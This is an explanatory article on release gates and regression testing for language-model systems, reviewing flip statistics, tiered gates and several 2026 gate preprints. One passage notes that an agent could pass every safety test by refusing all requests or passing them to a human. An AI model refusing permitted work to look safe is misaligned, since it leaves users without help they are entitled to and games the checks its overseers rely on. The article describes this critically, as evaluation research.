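Suppose a regression suite has 200 independent tests, and a working system passes each of them 99% of the time. The chance that it passes them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A gate that requires a perfect run would block an unchanged system 87% of the time. (Tests that tend to fail together produce more clean runs than this.)

Developers often respond to such a gate by rerunning failed tests. Allowing three attempts (pass@3) nearly eliminates false blocks, since a test with a 99% success rate fails all three only one time in a million. But a test whose success rate has dropped to 60% will still pass 94% of the time.

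Another option is to allow a few failures. An unchanged system will fail two of the 200 tests on average, and a limit of five failures would block it less than 2% of the time. But a candidate that always fails one test and is otherwise unchanged would still get through about 95% of the time. A limit on the number of failures can detect a general decline but can't reliably catch a regression on a single test.

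False alarms on slices add up in the same way. If a team checks 20 independent slices, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Small slices also hide real regressions. On a slice of 50 items, a fall from 90% to 80% means five more wrong answers. Treated as two separate samples, the two scores have a combined standard error of about 7 points:

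√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.071

The fall is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch a real fall of this size about 41% of the time. A paired test would also miss this fall, because even in the clearest case, with five negative flips and no positive ones, the result is just short of significant.

With 200 items in the slice, the same check would catch the fall about 88% of the time. Because the team has 20 slices to check, the standard correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate for each check by 20, to 0.25%. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but the check now catches the fall only about 51% of the time.

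Keeping the 5% limit and retesting each flagged slice on new items works better. An unchanged slice is again flagged by chance only 0.25% of the time, because it would have to fail both rounds, while a real fall from 90% to 80% is flagged in both rounds 78% of the time. Retesting takes few extra items because it covers only the flagged slices. The items have to be new because the slice was flagged for its results on the first set.

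### Different rules for different failures

Requiring perfection on every test blocks nearly everything, a limit on the number of failures doesn't protect any single test, and a narrow margin needs hundreds of items per slice. These constraints push teams towards tiers, with a different rule for each kind of failure:

| Tier | Example | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few severe behaviours | Revealing personal data, making an unauthorised payment | No failure in any trial |
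| Important slices | A major language or type of task | Loss within a margin chosen beforehand |
| Everything else | The test as a whole | Average at or above a target |

Song proposes a version of this for business agents that scores each test case by pass^k over three to five runs. Every case must pass for safety rules and for rules about when the agent must decline to answer. For quality rules, the required share might be 95%.

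In one of Song's examples, an agent approves customer reviews for publication. A developer edits its prompt to send fewer angry reviews to human staff. On 200 cases, the overall pass rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But the agent now approves 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data, such as an email address, so the gate blocks the edit. Song made these numbers up to show how the rule works, so they aren't evidence of how often such trade-offs occur. They are also inconsistent, since the counts for the separate categories actually add up to 95.5%.

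A rule of no failures is practical only for behaviours that a working system almost never gets wrong. With 200 trials, the chance of no failures is 13% if each trial has a 99% success rate, and 98% if the rate is 99.99%. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 100 good answers would cause as many false blocks as an agent that really failed that often. Song recommends checking safety rules with ordinary code rather than another language model where possible. A case the grader can't resolve counts as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule the team leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately.

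Passing the top tier can be falsely reassuring. By the 3/n bound, 100 clean trials (20 cases with five trials each) still allow a failure rate of up to about 3%. An agent could also pass every safety test by refusing all requests or handing them to a human. Song therefore also limits how often the agent may decline tasks it had the information and permission to complete.

Checking 20 middle-tier slices against a 3-point margin takes more than 17,000 items, at about 870 per slice. Most teams can do this for only a few slices, so regressions for all other users show up only in the average. The choice of slices therefore determines which users the gate protects. The candidate that raised overall accuracy by 3 points while breaking 50 Portuguese answers would pass unless the company had put Portuguese in the middle tier.

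Rules in any tier become ineffective if people can adjust them under pressure. Zeloni and colleagues keep a fixed list of critical checks, including checks for leaked personal data and missing source documents. Failing one blocks a release even if somebody has mistakenly configured it as advisory. Song restricts access to part of the test set so that developers can't tune prompts to it. If someone inspects a protected case to find a fault, the team moves the case to the ordinary suite and replaces it.

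### Strict blocking and its cost

The main argument for strict blocking is that missing a regression does much more harm than blocking a release unnecessarily. Zeloni and colleagues note that an unnecessary review takes up a consultant's time, whereas an unnoticed regression causes a production incident. Zhang (2026) argues in *AgentDevel* that for an agent people rely on at work, unreliable improvement can do more damage than no improvement. Some failures, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be undone by rolling back the release. A regression is also easiest to diagnose right after the change that caused it, before other changes are made.

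The argument against a strict gate is that blocking an improvement also harms people. The candidate in the 1,000-item example makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 requests. If the product handles 10 million requests a month, each month of delay means 300,000 more wrong answers. Users don't know that a better version exists, so nobody complains about the delay. Incident reports record false releases but not false blocks, so a team that learns only from incidents will keep making its gate stricter.

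Adding tests to a suite also raises the false-block rate if every test must pass. Song wants every serious failure to become a permanent test, retired only after a formal review, which protects against old faults but makes the suite grow. If an unchanged system has a 99% chance of passing each test, doubling the suite from 200 tests to 400 cuts its chance of passing them all from 13% to 2%.

The harm from a false block depends largely on what happens next. Users lose two days of improvement if the developers can repair the candidate in that time, and much more if the fault lies in the model's weights and needs months of retraining. A developer might also release the candidate to most users and keep the baseline for those the candidate would harm, such as people writing in Portuguese, but would then have to run both versions.

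The case for strict blocking seems strong for a few severe behaviours, such as leaking a user's data, because better answers for other users don't compensate the person affected. The case is much weaker for ordinary wrong answers, because blocking on any negative flip would stop nearly every update, including many that leave most users better off.

### Four gates and how they were tested

Four preprints from 2026 describe automated gates for language-model systems: Zhang's AgentDevel, Zeloni and colleagues' AGO AI Quality Gate, Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay*, and Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*. All four gates were tested by their own designers, and three of the papers have a single author.

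| Gate | Basis of the decision | Possible verdicts | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDevel (Zhang) | Positive and negative flips | Accept, reject | Public benchmarks |
| AgentAssay (Bhardwaj) | Success rates over repeated trials | Pass, fail, inconclusive | Experiments with five models in three scenarios |
| AGO AI Quality Gate (Zeloni and colleagues) | Probability of a loss beyond a margin, plus critical checks | Promote, review, block, not evaluable | Simulated test results |
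| Automated Self-Testing (Maiorano) | Five fixed thresholds | Promote, hold, rollback | More than 20 internal releases of one product |

Maiorano's gate is the only one with published results from real releases. Those releases were internal versions in a staging environment, a copy of the system that customers don't use. An IT consulting firm uses AGO with clients, but Zeloni and colleagues measured the accuracy of AGO's statistical gate only in simulation.

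### AgentDevel: deciding on flips

AgentDevel improves an agent in rounds. The current version attempts a set of development tasks, and a language model describes the failures without seeing the agent's prompt or code. The system then writes and runs scripts to find common patterns in the failures, and produces a single candidate meant to fix some of them. The candidate attempts the same tasks, and a release gate compares its results with the current version's, task by task.

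Zhang sets no universal threshold. The gate treats negative flips as the main risk and positive flips as evidence of repair. It also checks whether the repairs are the kind the candidate was meant to make. On StableToolBench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the gate accepted 8 of 11 candidates. Each accepted candidate broke 2 to 5 tasks, at most 0.7% of those the current version passed.

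The third candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, or 4.0% of those that had passed. A gate based on the average would have accepted it, but this gate rejected it, partly because only 41% of the candidate's fixes were on target. McNemar's test gives χ² = 2.4 for these flips, so it isn't clear that the candidate was better overall.

The last candidate fixed 2 tasks and broke 3. The gate rejected it for a regression rate of 0.4%, although it had earlier accepted a candidate that had a rate of 0.7% but fixed 30 tasks. Weighing losses against gains is sensible, but without a stated rule, another team can't reproduce the decisions or calculate the gate's error rates.

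To measure what the gate contributes, Zhang ran the system with and without it on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final score on held-out tasks | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| Fixed development tasks, all rounds | 214 | 230 |
| Broken development tasks, all rounds | 18 | 95 |
| Regression rate | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| "Bad releases" | 0 | 4 |

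The gate prevented about four-fifths of the regressions and lowered the final score by 0.8 points. Some of this apparent benefit follows from the design. Zhang defines a bad release as an accepted update whose regressions exceed a set limit, and measures those regressions on the same development tasks that the gate uses. A gate that rejects candidates with many negative flips will naturally accept few bad releases by this measure.

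The number of held-out tasks that broke would be more informative, but Zhang gives only the final score for those tasks. Regressions could differ greatly between the development and held-out sets. With the gate, the final agent passed 78.5% of the development tasks and scored 34.2 on the held-out ones, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the development set. A development task that stays fixed may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will handle tasks it has never seen.

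### AgentAssay: a third verdict

AgentAssay runs each scenario many times and defines a regression as a drop in the success rate larger than a chosen amount. If the trials can't distinguish a regression from chance, the verdict is "inconclusive".

A team still has to decide whether to release candidates with an inconclusive verdict. If the team releases them, the gate blocks only significant drops, with the perverse results described earlier. If the team holds them back, the gate works much like a non-inferiority test. The third verdict is useful mainly because the team has to make this choice openly.

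Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. The standard formula gives the same number if the baseline is known to succeed 90% of the time. If the team also has to estimate the baseline's rate, it needs about 210 trials of each version. Large drops take far fewer trials to detect. About 20 would usually reveal the drop in Bhardwaj's opening example, where a change of model cuts an agent's accuracy at routing customer requests from 93% to 71%.

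Running 100 trials on each of 50 scenarios takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so one regression check would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. Much of the paper is about lowering this cost.

One method, the sequential probability ratio test, stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a team wants to know whether a success rate is still 90% or has dropped to 80%. It keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at 80% to how likely they are at 90%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. With the error rates above, the team declares a regression when the ratio reaches 18 and clears the candidate when it falls to about 0.105. Five straight failures at the start are enough to declare a regression, and 20 straight successes are enough to clear the candidate.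 Bhardwaj reports that this method reduced the number of trials by 78%.

Another method records how the agent worked, such as which tools it called and how many steps it took, and tests whether the pattern has changed. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected 86% of changes, while counting passes and failures detected none. But a changed pattern isn't necessarily a regression, and a gate that blocked every change would also block many improvements. An agent that looks up two documents in a different order may do the job equally well, and Song advises against counting such differences as failures.

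A third method analyses recordings of earlier runs, so it requires no new model calls. It can check whether those runs broke any rules, but it can't show what a changed agent would do after departing from the recorded path.

The experiments covered an online shop, customer support and code generation. Their 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. The savings may well carry over to runs that cost hundreds of times more, but long and complex runs can also vary more, which means more trials are needed.

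### AGO AI Quality Gate: error rates in simulation

AGO tests systems that look up documents before they answer. Its critical checks come first, and failing any of them blocks a candidate regardless of its other results. Missing evidence can lead to a review or to the verdict "not evaluable", but never to a release.

The statistical part of the gate estimates the probability that the candidate is worse than the baseline by more than 3 points. For each slice and version, it first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then updates on the results. After 45 passes in 50 cases, for example, the most likely rate is 90%, but rates in the low 80s remain plausible. The program repeatedly draws a plausible rate for each slice and version, combines the slices by weight, and counts how often the candidate is more than 3 points behind. It blocks the candidate if this happens in at least 80%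 of the draws. In the stricter of two settings, it flags the candidate for human review if the share is at least 40%.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated test results for candidates whose true pass rate was 5 points below, equal to, or 5 points above the baseline's. They ran 1,000 comparisons at each of five test sizes, and compared the gate with a simple rule that releases any candidate whose score is no more than 3 points below the baseline's. In the table, "stopped" means either blocked or sent to review.

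| Items | Worse candidate released: simple rule | Worse candidate released: AGO | Unchanged candidate stopped: simple rule | Unchanged candidate stopped: AGO | Better candidate stopped: AGO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% | 28.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 43.7% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% | 4.1% |
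| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% | 0.6% |

AGO's false-release rate was 22% to 35%. It stopped 24% to 49% of unchanged candidates, but it sent most of these to review and blocked only 3% to 10% outright.

At every test size, AGO released fewer worse candidates than the simple rule but stopped more unchanged ones. With 200 items, it released 7 fewer of every 100 worse candidates and stopped 6 more of every 100 unchanged ones. Most of its advantage seems to come from being stricter, which a team could also achieve by tightening the simple rule. In AGO's more lenient setting, where reviews start at 50%, the false-release rate was 30% to 44%, sometimes higher than the simple rule's.

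The error rates are high mostly because the tests are small. When the two runs are separate samples, a 5-point drop on 200 items is still only about 1.4 standard errors, the same as the 10-point drop on a 50-item slice. Reducing both the false-release and false-block rates to 5% would take about 1,100 items per version. A paired test would need about 430 if 10% of the items flipped. AGO doesn't pair the runs, even when both versions answer the same questions. Its designers call this cautious because it exaggerates the uncertainty and so leads to more reviews. But it also pulls a high estimated risk back towards 50%, which turns some blocks into reviews. The designers list a paired version as future work.

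The 40% limit is also hard to reconcile with the designers' own view of the costs. By the formula at the start of this section, a 40% limit is appropriate when a false release costs only 1.5 times as much as a false block. If an incident costs 20 times as much as a review, the limit should be about 5%. At these test sizes, though, a 5% limit would send most unchanged candidates to review.

Resubmitting a bad candidate makes it more likely to pass the gate. If it has a 30% chance of passing each time, and the developers resubmit it twice with trivial changes and fresh test runs, the chance that it passes at least once is 66%.

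The simulation also assumes perfect grading. In a separate experiment, Zeloni and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to judge whether answers were supported by the retrieved documents. They measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen supported answer above an unsupported one, where guessing scores 50%. The cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 60%. GPT-4o scored 78%, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best subject. Grading errors make real regressions look smaller. If a judge classifies 80% of good answers and 80% of bad answers correctly, a true 5-point drop appears as a 3-point drop on average.

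### Automated Self-Testing: 38 runs on real builds

Maiorano tested an assistant that answers questions about marketing data, over four weeks of development. Each time a developer merged a change, the program put a bank of questions to the new build and measured five things, each with a fixed threshold:

| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
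| Context kept over several turns | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers that cite evidence where needed | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

A build that meets all five thresholds gets "promote". A narrow miss gets "hold", and a result below 70% of a threshold gets "rollback", which here means rejecting the build before release. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected 2. Both rejections were in the first two runs, where only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Without the citation measure, the gate would have promoted all 38.

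These thresholds don't compare a build with its predecessor, so the gate catches broken builds but can miss large regressions in builds that were working well. Earlier runs had completed 92% to 95% of tasks, and Maiorano set the limit at 80% to leave room for ordinary variation. A build that dropped from 95% to 81% would therefore pass. In the later runs, evidence coverage fell from 100% to 86% and the gate still promoted those builds, although the question bank had also changed.

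The safety threshold is lenient too. In 36 of the 38 runs the assistant failed at least one safety test, and the two exceptions were short runs of 13 questions. A rule allowing no failures would have blocked all but those two runs. The failures might mean that the assistant was unsafe or that the safety tests included minor faults, and a combined pass rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

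Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a rejection in later runs. This is weak evidence that the gate was right, because the later runs used the same kind of questions and the same measures, and no customers were using the builds. In a small study of 60 answers, two people judged the answers without knowing the program's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the answers but with the program on only 67% and 63%, which for one of them was no better than chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because 16 of the 20 answers that the program rejected were only slow, which a reader can't see. But a language model acting as judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the program had accepted, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off.

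The question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions during the study, while the share of completed tasks slowly declined. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, which is plausible, but a real regression would have looked the same. Song's procedure avoids this problem by running both the baseline and the candidate on the new version whenever the test set changes.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), a follow-up with 257 runs, raised the limit on response time from 15 to 25 seconds because the question bank had grown. It also added two kinds of test, one in which a language model asks a series of follow-up questions and one in which it plays a user with a goal, such as finding the best-scoring option and applying it to a project. Of 15 conversations with follow-up questions, 4 collapsed completely after a good first answer. Of the simulated users who wanted information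 and then an action, 23% got the right information but not the action.

Builds that did well on the original questions were no more likely to do well with simulated users. Under the written rules, all three kinds of test can block a release, but in practice only the original questions do so automatically. For the other two, someone has to read the results and decide whether to intervene.

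## Experiments that compare old and new model versions item by item

Since about 2021, researchers have given two versions of a model the same test items to measure how many negative flips an ordinary update causes and to find out whether developers can train a model to cause fewer. They began with image classifiers and with small language models that sort text into categories, then moved on to models that write their answers.

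### Image classifiers

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same photos, changing only the random starting weights. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test photos correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are negative flips, meaning photos the old copy labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong, replacing one copy with the other causes new errors on 5.2% of all test photos and leaves accuracy unchanged. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, with this one still caused new errors on about 3% of photos.

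To judge whether a flip rate is high, the researchers compare it with the rate they would expect if the two versions' errors had nothing to do with each other:

relative flip rate = negative flips / (old accuracy × new error rate)

Two copies of a smaller network were each wrong on about 30% of photos. If their errors were unrelated, flips would occur on 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of photos. The actual figure was 6.4%, so the copies shared most of their errors.

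The researchers' main remedy builds on distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce an older model's outputs as well as the correct answers. Ordinary distillation also passes on the old model's mistakes, so their version, focal distillation, gives a photo six times as much weight in the comparison with the old model's outputs if the old model got it right. They also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Averaging cancels many of the individual networks' quirks, so two ensembles resemble each other more than two single networks do.

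| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flips, share of all photos | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| Extra weight on photos the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed more than 60% of the flips and raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Giving extra weight to the photos the old model got right, without copying its outputs, barely helped, and on a second set of photos it raised flips from 7.8% to 11.1%. Ensembles did best, but both the old and the new version had to be ensembles, and each photo took 16 times as much computation. The researchers regard ensembles as a target for methods that need less computation, because few companies could afford to run them at scale.

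### Language classifiers

Xie and colleagues applied the same measure to updates of the small language model BERT. They retrained it with new random seeds or replaced it with a larger BERT or one of three models of other designs. On the four tasks in their main comparison, every update broke at least 1.98% of items, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on average. In detecting duplicate questions, the larger BERT gained 0.35 points but broke 2.8% of items, eight times the net gain.

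Distillation and ensembles both helped, but in different situations. These are averages over seven tasks:

| Update | Ordinary training | Distillation | Vote of five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT to a retrained copy | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| BERT to the larger BERT | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

A model and its retrained copy differ only by chance in training, and a vote evens out those differences. The larger BERT also differs systematically from the old model, and only distillation uses the old model's outputs to correct for that. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points with both remedies. On one task, however, distillation raised flips for the retrained copy from 3.6% to 4.3%.

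Developers can also reduce regressions without running an ensemble in live use. Xie and colleagues trained 20 copies of BERT to recognise paraphrases and picked the one that made the fewest errors on items the other copies answered correctly. Its flip rate was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for an average copy and 3.1% for a vote of five. This method requires extra training runs, but the chosen model takes no more computation to run than any other copy.

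Losses on some sentence patterns were much larger than these averages of a few percent. Xie and colleagues generated 500 sentence pairs for each of ten patterns, such as replacing a word with a synonym or turning an active sentence into a passive one. On one active-to-passive pattern, the old BERT had passed almost every pair, and the larger BERT broke 90% of them. Distillation cut that to 0.7%. But on a paraphrase pattern, the distilled model broke 99.9% of the pairs, compared with 12.5% for the larger BERT without distillation.

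Models tended to pass or fail nearly all of a pattern's 500 pairs, so each pattern is closer to one piece of evidence than to 500. Results also varied greatly with the random seed. Over five seeds, distillation lowered the average across all ten patterns from 38% to 20%. A team that uses distillation should retest its slices afterwards, because the method can lower the total number of flips and still create a new worst case.

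### Language models and compatibility adapters

Developers often build products by taking a general language model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for one task. When a new version of the general model comes out, they have to train the adapter again. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) retrained adapters for several updates of openly available models and tested the resulting models on everyday reasoning, school mathematics and summarizing conversations.

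The proposed remedy, a compatibility adapter, starts from the new version's adapter and trains it further on the same task. At each word or word fragment in the training text, the method checks whether the adapter predicts it correctly. If it does, the method trains the adapter to match the new model's probabilities; otherwise, it uses the old model's. The old model is needed only during training.

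The table gives results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fourth column is the third divided by the old model's accuracy.

| Update and test | Accuracy, old → new | Negative flips, of all items | Of items the old model got right | Flips with compatibility adapter, of all items | Accuracy with compatibility adapter |
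| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 → 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% | 6.1% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% | 3.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 1 → 2, GSM8K | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, GSM8K | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% | 4.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1 → 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% | 2.0% | 27.0% |

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that updates with small gains cause the most flips. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because an update can only lose correct answers that the old model had. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so no update could lose more than that, but its successor got more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved wrong.

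The compatibility adapter worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Llama on HellaSwag, it removed 40% of the flips, but accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors of any kind. Yan and colleagues' relative measure, which divides the flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, fell from 52% to 41%. Roughly half of the reduction in flips therefore came from higher accuracy and half from closer agreement with the old model. The researchers suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two versions, as an ensemble does.

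Copying the old model made results worse when it was much weaker than the new one. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the compatibility adapter lost 3 points of accuracy on mathematics and prevented almost no flips. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it slightly increased flips on HellaSwag.

For summaries, the researchers counted a negative flip whenever the new model's summary shared fewer words with a human-written one than the old model's did. Ordinary updates caused negative flips in 33% to 55% of summaries. Two equally good models would each produce the lower-scoring summary about half the time, so these rates mean little without a measure of how much worse the summaries became.

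### Are the flips only noise?

All these experiments compare a single answer from each version on each item. Even two identical systems can produce negative flips by chance, so many of the flips may be noise.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tests this objection with the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's margin of error. He asked two pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. For each question,

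RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

where p is the share of the ten answers that were right and S_diff is the standard error of the difference:

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the spread of p across the questions, and r measures how closely two random halves of the ten answers agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline. In both pairs, a change of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable.

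| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| All 2,000 questions: improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| All 2,000 questions: no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| All 2,000 questions: worsened | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Of those left: improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Of those left: no reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
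| Of those left: worsened | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The excluded questions are those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. The first set of percentages for Llama implies 426 changed questions and the second implies 591. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The threshold of two answers in ten is also too low for some questions. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more in about 50% of comparisons by chance. The method doesn't account for this because it uses one margin of error for every question, and that margin is small because many questions are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. Cacioli reports that using separate margins for easy and hard questions flagged even more changes, which is difficult to reconcile with this calculation.

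He also shuffled the old and new labels 1,000 times to see what counts would arise by chance. For Qwen, the 306 improvements slightly exceeded the chance limit of 299, but the 254 declines did not. Tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions to decide whether it improved or worsened would give almost exactly the same limit. If the shuffling worked this way, it tested whether improvements outnumbered declines, so it can't show whether the changes themselves were noise.

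The size of the changes is better evidence. If both versions answered every remaining question correctly half the time, the rate at which chance has the most effect, their scores would differ by four or more answers out of ten on about 11.5% of questions. That is about 110 of the 952 Llama questions and 75 of the 652 Qwen questions. Cacioli found about 300 changes that large for Llama, even using the smaller Llama count, and about 470 for Qwen. The median change among Qwen's changed questions was nine answers in ten. Random variation between answers therefore can't explain most of the large shifts.

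Comparing a single run of each model version can produce false changes and miss many real ones. Cacioli compared the index with a single run of each Llama version, in which the model always picked its most probable next word. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index classed as changed. Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question, which seems a sensible minimum for any item where a regression would block a release.

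A second kind of chance, from training, makes retrained copies of the same model disagree. A developer can't blame these flips on the design of the update, but they are still real regressions for a user who receives the new copy, because that user will keep getting the wrong answer however often they ask.

Lucky guesses are a third source of flips. When a model picks the right option by luck and its successor doesn't, the successor has lost no ability. Sheng and Lu found flip rates of 29% to 47% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, but the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so those rates are poor evidence of lost knowledge.

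Some of the losses also follow a pattern by subject. Llama 3.1 had more declines than improvements in physics, and Qwen 3 had more in law, although each improved in the other three subjects. Changes on individual questions were almost unrelated between the two model pairs, with a correlation of 0.11. Part of the decline on questions the old models answered well occurs because a question that scored ten out of ten can only stay the same or get worse. That effect should be similar in every subject, so it doesn't explain why one model declined in physics and the other in law.

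The test procedure can change whether an update shows a gain or a loss. Cacioli measured a gain of 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 on his four subjects. Sheng and Lu compared the same two models on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, taking one direct answer to each, and found a loss of 0.6 points.

### Predicting which answers will break

A team that could predict which requests an update will break could send them to a human or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (August 2026) looked for warning signs in the six updates they studied, using two tests in each of three areas: multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Among items the old model got right, the share the new model got wrong ranged from 2.6% in one update on school mathematics to 55% in another on competition mathematics, even though accuracy rose by 1.8 points in the latter case.

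The simplest warning sign is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Other signs compare the two versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much more probability the new model gives its answer than the old model gives that same answer. A large difference means the update changed the model's behaviour on that request.

Sheng and Lu score each sign by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that didn't flip. A perfect sign scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had got right, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 in the five updates they compare directly.

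Operators of a live system don't know which answers the old model would have got right. When the researchers included all the questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence is a fair sign of a wrong answer, and if the old model got the question right, a wrong answer from the new model is a flip. But the full set includes many questions that both versions get wrong, and low confidence picks these out too, even though they are not flips.

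Likelihood drift's score fell less without the labels, from 0.80 to 0.76 in one update on a programming test and from 0.74 to 0.72 in another update on a different programming test. It often added information on programming and on the harder mathematics test, where a fluent, confident answer can still contain a mistake. But it didn't help in every update, and on some tests it was hardly better than guessing. The programming results also rest on few cases, with only 10 to 17 flips per update on the smaller test. Combining several signs rarely beat the best single one, though nobody knows beforehand which sign will be best.

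The old model's confidence is evidence in the dispute about noise. If flips were mostly uncertain answers that changed by chance, the old model should have been unsure of them. It was unsure on MMLU-Pro, where the scores were 0.74 to 0.84. On the smaller programming test, the scores were only 0.44 to 0.64, so the old model had written many of the programs that broke with ordinary confidence.

### Sending risky requests back to the old model

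Falling back on the old model fixes negative flips but also undoes positive ones. In the 1,000-item example, with 80 positive and 50 negative flips, sending a random 10% of requests to the old model would fix 5 errors and bring back 8. To reduce total errors, a warning sign used to choose those requests must flag negative flips at more than 1.6 times the rate of positive ones.

Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests and highlighted three cases. The last column shows the change in accuracy when they chose the requests by comparing the two versions.

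| Update and test | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Flips repaired, using new model's confidence | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, short programs | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, programming problems | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma update shows a clear gain, and that gain of 1.8 points on a 164-problem test is about 3 problems. The researchers also chose the warning sign for each case after seeing the results, which a team deploying a new model can't do. In the Gemma case, the sign required the old model to write its own answer to every request, so a company would have to run both versions on all its traffic to use the old one's answers for a tenth of it.

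Fallback could still make sense where one negative flip does as much harm as several positive flips do good. A team might then accept no gain in accuracy, or even a small loss, to reduce negative flips. But the warning signs miss most flips, and even the best result in the table left 60% of them in place.

### When a component breaks but the answer doesn't

Many products look up documents before they answer, and their developers may replace the search component without changing the language model. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword search method, with three neural search models. They counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant passage.

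All three replacements for keyword search found relevant passages for more questions, but each also failed on some that keyword search had handled. On a set of 3,452 questions, with ten results per search, one replacement raised the number of successful searches from 1,600 to 2,959. It fixed 1,422 and broke 63, or 3.9% of the old successes. On a smaller set of financial questions, the replacements broke 9% to 12%. To check how much any change would disturb the results, the researchers also slightly altered the settings of the keyword search itself. This broke 20 to 23 searches on the 3,452 questions, while the replacements broke 63 to 97.

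Irankhah and Arif then gave the passages to a language model and checked its answers on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two articles. Of 424 broken searches across the three replacements, 76 (18%) turned a right answer into a wrong one. That share is low because the model had been right with the old passages in only 79 cases. It stayed right without the lost passage in just three of those. The same broken searches might do more damage with a better model, which would have answered more of the questions correctly to begin with.

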